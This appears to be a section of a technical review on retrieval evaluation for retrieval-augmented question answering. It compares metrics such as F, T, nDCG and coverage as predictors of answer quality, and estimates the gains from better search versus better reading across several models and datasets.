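Instead of splitting errors, some researchers look for the retrieval measure that best predicts answer quality. Schwartz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini answer questions from the first K documents of a search. The same model then graded each answer from 1 to 5 against an ideal one based on all the relevant documents. They compared several measures, including F and a new one called T:

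F = n / (αK + (1 − α)N)

T = (1 − α)n − α(K − n)/K

Here n is the number of relevant documents among the K results, N is the number in the whole collection, and α sets how much irrelevant results count. At α = 0, F is classical recall, and at α = 1 it is precision. T can be computed without N.

The best measure depended on how K compared with N, which ranged from 2 to 15. When K was no larger than N, T beat nDCG, a standard measure that gives more credit to relevant documents near the top. T also matched or beat F, except on one collection of web search questions. When K was much larger than N, nDCG did best on scientific abstracts, probably because so many irrelevant documents made the order matter. Estimating N from the first 2K results sometimes predicted answer quality better than the true N. The comparison favours F and T somewhat, because Schwartz and colleagues chose the α that gave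 the highest correlation on each part of the data, and nDCG has no such setting.

Some irrelevant documents do more harm than others. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) proposes a measure that penalises distracting passages. Its correlation with accuracy was on average ten points higher than nDCG's, a 36% increase, which implies correlations of about .38 for the new measure and .28 for nDCG. Both therefore leave most of the variation in accuracy unexplained. Avoiding distracting passages gave at most 2% more correct answers when a relevant passage was present. When none was present, it halved the number of wrong answers because the reader more often declined to answer.

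*Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 search setups on two text collections and found that measures of how many distinct facts the results cover predict the completeness of a long report better than measures of relevance do. The link between coverage and completeness was weaker for a system that searches repeatedly, since it can adapt its queries to make up for a weak search engine.

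A high correlation with answer quality doesn't prove that a metric measures retrieval well. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) found that several retrieval metrics agreed more closely with people's ratings of the answers than with recall of the recorded passages. One of them, claim recall, had a correlation of nearly .7 with the ratings. According to the paper, judging the retrieved documents probably can't explain all of this. Another possible explanation is that recall of the recorded passages misses answers found elsewhere, which claim recall can count.

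### When better recall improves the answers

The formula gives a rough estimate of what a better search or a better reader would add:

gain from perfect search = (1 − recall) × (accuracy with sufficient material − accuracy with insufficient material)

gain from perfect reading = recall × (1 − accuracy with sufficient material)

| Reader and questions | Perfect search | Perfect reading |
|---|---|---|
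| FLAN-T5 on Huang's made-up facts, 47.3% recall | 37 points | 13 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro on MuSiQue | 19 points | 7 points |
| GPT-4o on HotpotQA | 7 points | 12 points |
| Gemma 2 27B on MuSiQue | 7 points | 34 points |

Recall is a good guide to the final answers in the first two rows and a poor one in the last two. It generally works best when the questions are about private, recent or obscure facts and the reader reliably uses the retrieved text. It is misleading when the reader already knows many answers, when the answers are easy to guess, or when the right response is often to decline.

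These gains are approximate. The questions that a search misses are often harder, so the reader may do worse on them even after the search finds the facts. A judge's mistakes also narrow the measured gap between the two accuracies, so the gains from search in the last three rows may be underestimated. The formula also assumes that the reader stays as accurate as before, but in Muthyam's test the reader became less accurate when the search returned more chunks.

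Recall can be more stable than accuracy. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated a run against the full collections, the model received an identical prompt for 292 of the 293 claims but still changed its verdict on 32. Accuracy on FEVER 2.0 fell from 57.0% to 51.6%. Anyone who compares searches by accuracy alone can mistake such noise for an improvement.

Low recall also doesn't always mean the ranking needs work. When Huang's agent kept only its five latest facts and chose among them by similarity to the question, all 319 misses in 600 questions were facts it had already discarded, so a stronger retriever recovered none of them.
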